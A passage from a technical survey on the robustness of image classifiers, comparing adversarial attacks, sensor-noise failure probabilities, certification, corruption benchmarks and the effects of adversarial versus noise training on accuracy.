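4. Repeat this 256 times and record the share of perturbations that cause an error.

At κ = 0 the perturbations are ordinary random noise, and as κ increases they approach the attack. Rossolini's reference value for κ is the fourth root of the number of pixel values in an image, or about 20 for ImageNet. At that value the noise still dominates.

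The main tests used 2,000 ImageNet photographs, four networks and six attacks. The next table gives the results for VGG-16, an older convolutional network, and ViT-B, a transformer, at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. "Risk" is the directional risk at the reference value.

| Attack | VGG-16: success | VGG-16: risk | ViT-B: success | ViT-B: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 100% | 3.6% | 100% | 1.9% |
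| PGD, 5 steps | 100% | 4.1% | 97.7% | 2.5% |
| PGN | 99.9% | 10.1% | 99.9% | 5.0% |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 15.1% | 99.8% | 6.5% |
| FGSM | 96.2% | 18.6% | 70.1% | 8.1% |
| DN | 99.9% | 23.4% | 87.8% | 8.2% |

PGD is projected gradient descent, the standard strong attack. FGSM takes a single step and is considered weak, yet noise around its perturbations causes errors four to five times as often as noise around those from 20-step PGD. DN is Rossolini's own attack, which averages its steps over noisy variations of the current perturbation to find wider regions of error. The other two networks and CIFAR-10 showed a similar pattern. Rossolini concludes that success rates alone can mislead engineers who care about safety, and recommends reporting both numbers.

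The differences between attacks are more convincing than the low percentages, because the risk can be low even when the region of error is wide. Rossolini reads a low risk as a sign that the attack found a narrow, isolated region of error. Suppose instead that the boundary is flat and 0.5 away, so that the region of error is as wide as possible, and an attack of ℓ2 length 2.0 goes straight across the boundary. At the reference value, the random perturbations move only about 0.1 in the attack's direction, so the measured risk is still zero.

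This also explains how Rossolini's results can be compatible with those of Ford and colleagues, who see adversarial examples and errors under noise as two signs of the same weakness. The distance to the decision boundary determines both, but noise has to be much larger than an attack to reach the boundary.

Rossolini also found that with κ = 5, close to pure noise, the images at high risk were mostly ones on which the model already had low confidence. For ViT-B at κ = 20, no image with a confidence above 80% had a risk of 50% or more. An engineer could therefore use low confidence to choose which images to test with more noise, even though attackers can easily produce confident errors.

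### Models that fail the proof but not in use

The example sensor's noise in full light has σ = 1.8 brightness steps and an ℓ2 length of about 2.7 on a full-size photograph. Suppose a model's nearest error is at an ℓ2 distance of 0.5 from the photograph. The model is then not robust at radius 2.7, so no certifier can prove that it is. But if the decision boundary is flat, it is about 71 standard deviations of the noise away, and the chance that the noise reaches it is less than one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. A manufacturer who insisted on a certificate that covers the noise would therefore reject a model that the noise has almost no chance of affecting.

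A failure probability also fits the way engineers assess other equipment. Zhao notes that safety standards such as IEC 61508 limit how often a system may fail, for instance per hour of operation or each time a plant needs an emergency shutdown. A list of certified images gives no failure rate for noise outside the ball. Zhao adds that turning a model's failure probability into one for the whole system is still an open problem, because the system may have backups and human supervisors.

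### A probability for which noise?

A failure probability depends on the assumed noise distribution, and small errors in that distribution can change it greatly. Suppose a test correctly measures a failure rate of one in a million at the sensor's current noise level, and the decision boundary is flat. If the sensor warms up and σ rises by 20%, the rate becomes 37 in a million. If σ rises by 50%, it becomes about 770 in a million.

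Correlation can do more damage. Suppose the boundary lies in the direction of a uniformly brighter image, and 1% of each value's variance comes from an error that all 150,528 values share. Each pixel's σ is unchanged, so an engineer who measured pixels one at a time wouldn't notice the correlation, but the failure rate rises from one in a million to about 45%.

The estimated failure probability also stops being valid when noise samples are selected for their effect, as with the alarm that sounds on its single worst frame. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) argues that worst-case behaviour will matter more as models take on higher-stakes work, and treats resistance to attacks as a simpler proxy for that behaviour.

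A certificate remains valid after all of these changes, although more of the noise may fall outside its ball. To calculate how much, an engineer needs only the distribution of the perturbation's norm, which is easier to measure than the joint distribution of 150,528 errors.

*Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise for engineers who don't know the noise distribution. It defines robustness as the lowest probability of a correct label under any distribution in a permitted set. If the set contains every distribution inside the ball, one of them puts all its probability on the worst perturbation, so the measure equals worst-case robustness. A smaller set gives a value between worst-case robustness and the probability under any single distribution in the set.

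To estimate this minimum, they train a small network to generate harmful noise. It produces a mixture of several Gaussian distributions at low resolution, enlarges the result to the size of the image and limits it to the ball. They then draw noise from the trained generator and count the errors on new images. The next table gives the share of correct labels for a CIFAR-10 classifier at three ℓ∞ radii, counting only images that it classifies correctly without noise:

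| Perturbation | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 99.7% | 99.3% | 97.3% |
| Learned noise, same distribution for every image | 97.5% | 91.1% | 73.3% |
| Learned noise, distribution depends on the image | 98.7% | 95.0% | 84.2% |
| PGD attack | 34.9% | 6.3% | 0.05% |

Uniform noise is an optimistic assumption, but the learned figures aren't guaranteed minimums either. A generator that can adapt to each image could ignore the image, so its true minimum can't be higher than that of a generator that uses one distribution for every image. At 16/255 its measured value was about 11 points higher, so the training missed the worst distribution by at least that much. Wang and colleagues describe the method as an estimator, and an engineer shouldn't treat its results as proofs.

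The permitted set should also match the sensor. Enlarging low-resolution noise makes smooth patches, which look more like uneven shading than electronic noise. For a real camera, an engineer would use measurements to limit the set, for example to a range of σ and a maximum shared error.

### Using a certificate to save draws

Engineers don't have to choose between the two kinds of guarantee. If the model classifies x correctly and has a certificate there, it can fail only when the noise leaves the ball, so

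P(failure) = P(outside) × P(failure, given outside).

An engineer can then run the network only on noise that falls outside the ball. Drawing the noise and checking its norm takes almost no time compared with running the network. If 1% of the noise falls outside, showing a failure rate below one in a million takes 30,000 runs instead of 3 million.

For the device with five instruments, about 1.3% of noise draws fall outside a certified ℓ∞ ball of radius 3σ, and about 40,000 runs are enough. On a full-size photograph with strong noise, nearly every draw falls outside the ball, so the certificate doesn't reduce the number of runs needed.

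## Do models hardened against worst-case perturbations also cope better with ordinary noise?

A certificate holds inside its ball regardless of the training method. Outside the ball, a network hardened against small perturbations may still handle noise better than an ordinary one, but this is a side benefit that the certificate doesn't guarantee. Researchers have to measure it, and results for one dataset or network may not hold for another.

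Most of the measurements concern adversarial training. For each training photograph, an attack algorithm searches the ε-ball for a perturbation that maximizes the network's error, and training then adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered photograph. The trained network usually resists attacks better, but it has no certificate.

The flat-boundary formula gives a reason to expect hardened models to cope better with noise too. If a photograph is 0.16 from the decision boundary in ℓ2 distance, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.08 changes its label 2.3% of the time. Training that moves the boundary to 0.32 would reduce this to about 0.003%.

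### The corruption benchmarks

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, introduced ImageNet-C to measure how classifiers cope with everyday image damage instead of attacks. ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C, its counterpart for small pictures, apply 15 corruptions to the usual test photographs:

- Noise: Gaussian, photon and impulse noise
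- Blur: poor focus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- Digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 corruptions has five severities, and researchers often report one average over all 75 combinations. That average isn't much help to an engineer concerned about sensor noise. Only three of the corruptions are noise, so a network's average can rise while its accuracy under noise falls.

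### Gains in noise, losses in fog

Ford and colleagues compared three networks on CIFAR-10-C. One had ordinary training, one was a publicly available network with adversarial training, and one was trained on images with added Gaussian noise, whose σ varied at random between 0 and 0.1. The table gives their accuracy, averaged over the five severities, for a slightly different set of 15 corruptions that includes speckle noise but not Gaussian noise.

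| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Noise training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise (three kinds) | 58.5% | 77.8% | 88.1% |
| Frosted-glass blur | 51.1% | 80.2% | 79.6% |
| Other blur (four kinds) | 80.5% | 82.2% | 75.8% |
| Snow | 83.3% | 82.6% | 87.3% |
| Fog | 90.4% | 72.7% | 71.5% |
| Brightness | 94.0% | 87.1% | 91.8% |
| Contrast | 92.2% | 77.0% | 58.9% |
| Distortion, pixelation, JPEG | 78.7% | 84.2% | 87.1% |
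| All 15 | 76.3% | 80.9% | 81.2% |

On noisy images, adversarial training raised accuracy by 19 points and noise training raised it by 30. Adversarial training also helped with blur, but nearly all of that gain came from frosted-glass blur, which the benchmark simulates by shuffling nearby pixels. Both methods did badly on fog and low contrast. At the most severe contrast setting, accuracy was 85.7% for the ordinary network, 55.3% after adversarial training and 19.4% after noise training.

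Some of these losses probably occur on clean photographs too. The ordinary network classifies about 95% of clean photographs correctly and 94.9% of those in the mildest fog, so this fog barely affects it. In the same fog, accuracy was 86.8% after adversarial training and 91.5% after noise training. Adversarial training therefore probably lowers accuracy on clean photographs by roughly eight points, and noise training by roughly three.

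Ford and colleagues had no adversarially trained network for ImageNet, but training with noise of σ up to 0.4 had similar effects there. Accuracy rose from 40.3% to 67.5% on images with Gaussian noise, but fell from 60.0% to 54.0% on images with fog and from 75.9% to 74.2% on clean photographs.

Most of the accuracy gained from noise training disappeared when the noisy photographs were saved as JPEGs. On the published version of ImageNet-C, which uses JPEGs, noise training raised accuracy under Gaussian noise only from 36.6% to 40.3%. Under the strongest Gaussian noise, the noise-trained network was 57% accurate on uncompressed images and 10% accurate on compressed ones, though the two look almost the same to a person. Many cameras also compress their pictures, so an engineer should test a network on files from the camera itself.

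Training on noisy images works well when the noise is as weak as a good camera's. Ford and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 networks on noisy images and tested each at the noise level it was trained on. Accuracy was 96.0% at a σ of 1.6 brightness steps, which is close to the example sensor's noise in full light, and 94.8% at 6.4 steps. It fell to 77.5% at 38 steps, even though that network had learned its noisy training photographs almost perfectly.

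### Fine detail and broad patterns

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Lopes and colleagues (2019) looked for what fog and contrast have in common. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns. Low-frequency patterns vary slowly across the picture, while high-frequency patterns change from one pixel to the next. Fog and contrast mostly alter low frequencies. Gaussian noise alters all frequencies equally, so it has a larger share of high frequencies than natural photographs, which consist mainly of low ones.

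An ordinary network relies partly on fine detail that people hardly notice. Yin and colleagues removed the low frequencies from ImageNet photographs, leaving pictures that looked almost blank, and networks trained on them still reached more than 50% accuracy. Their explanation for the results in the table is that noise and attacks make fine detail unreliable, so hardened networks learn to rely on broad patterns instead. This makes them more vulnerable when fog or low contrast disturbs those patterns.

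One experiment added noise with an ℓ2 length of 8, limited to certain frequencies, to CIFAR-10 images. When the noise contained only the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the networks trained with adversarial examples or with noise. When it contained only high frequencies, those two networks did far better than the ordinary one.

A flat boundary can produce the same reversal. The lowest-frequency noise in this test combines nine patterns per colour and ordinary noise combines 1,024, so at the same total length the low-frequency noise is about 11 times as strong along each of its patterns. Yin and colleagues also found that attacks on an ordinary network mostly alter fine detail, while attacks on an adversarially trained one shift towards broad patterns. Adversarial training may therefore move the boundary farther away overall but leave its nearest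 point in a direction where low-frequency noise is very strong.

Frequency doesn't fully explain robustness to corruptions. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog, expecting it to help. The network became more robust to low-frequency noise, but its accuracy in the severest fog fell from 74.3% to 46.3%. AutoAugment, a varied set of image changes that a search program had chosen to improve accuracy on clean images, worked better, improving accuracy on nearly all of the corruptions.

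### The training radius

*A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) reports that ℓ∞ adversarial training can strongly reduce accuracy on ImageNet-C, especially in fog and low contrast, and also reduces accuracy on corrupted handwritten digits.

In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) suggest that such results arose because earlier researchers used existing networks whose training radius suited attacks, without checking whether it suited corruptions. Kireev and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier, at several radii. Average accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was about 75% with ordinary training, 82.7% with an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255, and 73.8% with the usual radius of 8/255.

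They then searched for the best radius for each norm and dataset. ImageNet-100 is a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes.

| Dataset | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 95.1% | 74.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 93.3% | 82.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial, ℓ2 | 93.6% | 83.4% |
| ImageNet-100 | Ordinary | 86.6% | 47.5% |
| ImageNet-100 | Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 86.5% | 47.7% |
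| ImageNet-100 | Adversarial, ℓ2 | 86.3% | 48.4% |

On CIFAR-10, this is a good trade-off, with a gain of eight or nine points and a loss of less than two. On the larger photographs, the best radius did no harm but helped little. The ℓ2 version improved results on all four groups of corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, but results on fog and contrast individually still got worse with every method.

Kireev and colleagues' figures don't clearly support their claim that adversarial training works better than noise training. Noise training reached 80.5% accuracy on corrupted images when every training image was noisy. When only half were noisy, it reached 85.0%, higher than either adversarial result, and 93.2% on clean images. Its gains were mostly on noise, the type of corruption that matters most for a sensor.

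Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2019), in *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, conclude that robustness to attacks is independent of robustness to common perturbations, which in their study include blur, rotation and loss of contrast as well as noise. They also found that training on carefully selected perturbations can make a network more robust to others it hasn't seen.

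Calling robustness to noise independent of robustness to worst-case perturbations seems too strong, because adversarial training has often helped a great deal with noise. Independence is more plausible for rotations and contrast changes. These move an image far from the original in a particular direction, and the distance to the nearest error is little help in predicting how the model behaves there.

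### Where a flat boundary fails

Hardening improves robustness to Gaussian noise, as the flat-boundary formula predicts, but not by the predicted amount. If the boundary is flat, hardening should increase the distance to the nearest error and the noise level σ that gives a 1% error rate by the same factor. In Ford and colleagues' tests, adversarial training and noise training each increased both quantities, but adversarial training had more effect on the distance and noise training had more effect on σ.

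Failed defences give some further support. Ford and colleagues tested several ImageNet defences that had seemed to resist attacks until researchers found better ones. None of these defences improved accuracy in Gaussian noise, as expected if they had only made errors harder to find without moving the decision boundary. A noise test can therefore catch a false claim of robustness with little computation. But Hendrycks and Dietterich found that one defence attackers had already bypassed gave substantial robustness to common perturbations, so passing a broader test doesn't show that a network resists attacks.

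Kireev and colleagues trained a network only on pictures with noise of σ = 0.05 and found that its average loss was higher on clean pictures than on pictures with noise slightly weaker than σ = 0.05. (Training minimises the loss, which is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability.) A flat boundary can't explain this, because adding noise to a correctly classified picture would then only make errors more likely. The network had adapted to one strength of noise, and its loss was higher in both weaker and stronger noise.

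This could be a problem for a camera that works by day and by night. Using clean pictures for half of the training reduced the effect. The adversarially trained network with an ℓ2 radius of 0.1 didn't show this effect. This is probably because its training covers the inside of the ball, whereas noise of a fixed strength nearly always has about the same length.

The MNIST network that did worse than an ordinary one in Gaussian noise is a clearer exception. Most pixels in these handwritten digits are nearly black or nearly white, so a network can become robust by comparing each pixel with a threshold. If the threshold is 0.4, a black pixel still counts as black after any change of up to 0.3. But Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 pushes about one black pixel in eleven over the threshold, which leaves the digit covered in specks.

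Ford and colleagues also tested the hardened network on digits with random pixels turned black. It classified 27.5% of them correctly, compared with 81.4% for the ordinary network. On clean digits, the hardened network scored 98.4% and the ordinary one 99.2%. Adversarial training had moved nearby errors farther from the clean digits without making the network better at reading noisy ones.

### What a robustness score leaves out

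In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared adversarial training with methods designed for random perturbations, using 229 networks and seven datasets. They conclude that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free", and suggest that separate methods for random noise may have limited practical use.

Their main score for noise counts only images that the network classifies correctly when clean because, they argue, a network that keeps giving the same wrong answer isn't robust in any useful sense. That is reasonable for a robustness score, but it hides the loss of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a standard adversarially trained network scores 99.6% in the weakest noise, compared with 97.6% for an ordinary network, but its clean accuracy is 83.8%, compared with 94.9% for the ordinary network.

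Multiplying the score by clean accuracy gives the share of all test images that a network classifies correctly both with and without noise. The next table shows this share for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The noise is uniform, so "±0.03" means each value moves by a random amount of up to 0.03. The attack column gives accuracy under AutoAttack, a demanding set of attacks.

| Training | Clean | Under attack | Noise ±0.03 | Noise ±0.08 | Noise ±0.12 | Seconds per pass |
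|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.9% | 0% | 92.6% | 72.3% | 44.6% | 3 |
| Uniform noise | 94.2% | about 0% | 93.3% | 85.6% | 66.4% | 3 |
| Gaussian noise | 93.3% | – | 92.8% | 89.8% | 79.6% | – |
| CVaR | 89.9% | about 0% | 88.7% | 78.9% | 61.4% | 61 |
| PGD | 83.8% | 46.3% | 83.5% | 82.1% | 79.5% | 30 |
| KL-PGD | 87.6% | 44.8% | 87.2% | 85.7% | 82.9% | 27 |
| AT-PR | 86.4% | 44.0% | 86.1% | 84.7% | 82.4% | 160 |

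CVaR draws several random perturbations per image and concentrates on the most harmful ones. PGD is standard adversarial training, and KL-PGD is a variant that searches for the perturbation that most changes the network's output. AT-PR also uses attacks, but picks those surrounded by the largest region of errors. The last column gives the time for one pass through the training images.

At ±0.03, the ordinary network is more accurate than every adversarially trained one, and the two networks trained with noise are slightly more accurate still. This noise has a standard deviation of about 4.4 brightness steps, more than twice the example sensor's noise in full light. At ±0.08, where the standard deviation is about 12 steps, Gaussian noise training has the highest accuracy in the table. Adversarial training has the highest accuracy only at ±0.12, where the standard deviation is about 18 steps,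 more than the example sensor's noise at 1/64 of full light.

On CIFAR-10, an engineer who expects only moderate noise would lose several points of accuracy by choosing adversarial training, and each training pass would take about ten times as long. An engineer who also expects attacks would have good reason to accept these drawbacks, because noise training gives almost no protection against attacks.

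Zhang and colleagues also found that, in ±0.03 noise, the standard adversarially trained network scored 11.4 points lower on test pictures than on its training pictures. With uniform noise training, the gap was 4.8 points. A score from the training data would therefore overstate how well an adversarially trained network copes with noise in use.

### Training on less extreme attacks

In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) try to improve accuracy under noise by training on less extreme attacks. Their program starts from a random picture and repeatedly adds a little noise, then moves the picture towards the original and a higher loss. When the network learns from a batch of these pictures, those with a very high loss count for less.

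On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the new method had 82.4% clean accuracy, compared with 82.0% for standard adversarial training and 93.8% for ordinary training. At the largest noise scale, 0.2, it scored 80.6%, compared with 77.0% for standard adversarial training. Its accuracy under a PGD attack was lower, at 32.5% compared with 45.8%. Even within the same family of methods, better results in random noise can therefore come with much worse resistance to attacks.

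The new method's score at a scale of 0.2, multiplied by its clean accuracy, is 66%, compared with 63% for standard adversarial training and 15% for ordinary training. At the smallest scale, 0.1, an older method, clean logit pairing, scores slightly higher than the new one, 79.4% against 78.8%. The main comparison doesn't include a network trained on random noise, so it doesn't show whether the new method would beat that simpler option.

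It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the weighting. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir multiply each picture's weight by e^(−βf), where f is its loss, and give 0.001 as an example of β. At that value, a loss of 10 lowers the weight by only 1%. Yet adding the weights to a fast one-step form of adversarial training raised one CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under a PGD attack from 0% to 42.6%, while three similar tests showed almost no change. Zhang and colleagues describe the one-step results as irregular, and chance differences between training runs could account for much of the variation.

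### Clean accuracy and corruption accuracy

In *A Study on Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Prototypical Learning*, Zarei Sabzevar, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with five kinds of adversarial training at 8/255, including the standard method (AT) and their own (Adv-DPNP).

| Method | Clean accuracy | Average on CIFAR-10-C | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
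| Adv-DPNP | 84.6% | 76.7% | 49.2% |
| AT | 83.8% | 76.2% | 48.2% |
| TRADES | 81.4% | 73.8% | 49.0% |
| AT-HE | 80.3% | 73.2% | 47.3% |
| MART | 79.6% | 69.0% | 48.2% |

The methods rank in the same order by accuracy on clean images and on corrupted images, but in a different order by resistance to attacks. For example, TRADES resists attacks better than AT but does worse on corrupted images. The comparison covers only five networks, but the pattern fits Kireev and colleagues' explanation that a large training radius harms accuracy on corrupted images by lowering clean accuracy.

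Zarei Sabzevar and colleagues don't report an ordinary network's accuracy on the corrupted images. Kireev and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-18 averaged 74.6% on a similar set, so three of these five networks might do no better than an ordinary one. The averages also combine noise with blur, weather and digital changes, so we can't tell from them which method would suit a noisy sensor.

### Networks trained for certification

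There is little evidence about certified networks. The experiments above used networks trained against attacks or on random noise. Training for certification often lowers clean accuracy much further, so their results may not apply to certified networks.

The clean accuracies in Kaulen's benchmark give a rough idea of how its networks would do on corrupted pictures. His standard CIFAR-10 network for an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 classifies 57% of clean pictures correctly. An ordinary network averages about 75% on CIFAR-10-C, so his network would have to do much better on corrupted pictures than on clean ones to match it. It could still do about as well as an ordinary network in strong noise, where the one in the Ford comparison averaged 58.5%. The network for 2/255 has a clean accuracy of 84%, so it could lose some accuracy on corrupted pictures and still match the ordinary network, but this would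 have to be tested.

Randomized smoothing offers a better reason to expect good results under sensor noise, because Cohen and colleagues trained their networks on images with the same Gaussian noise that the method adds before each vote. If that noise has σ = 0.25 and the sensor adds independent noise of 7.3 brightness steps, or 0.029, the total is √(0.25² + 0.029²), or about 0.252. This is less than 1% stronger than the noise the network was trained on, so its votes should hardly change. Accuracy on clean images is lower, however, at 67% on ImageNet for the best smoothed model at radius 0.5, compared with 76% for the ordinary network that Ford and colleagues used.
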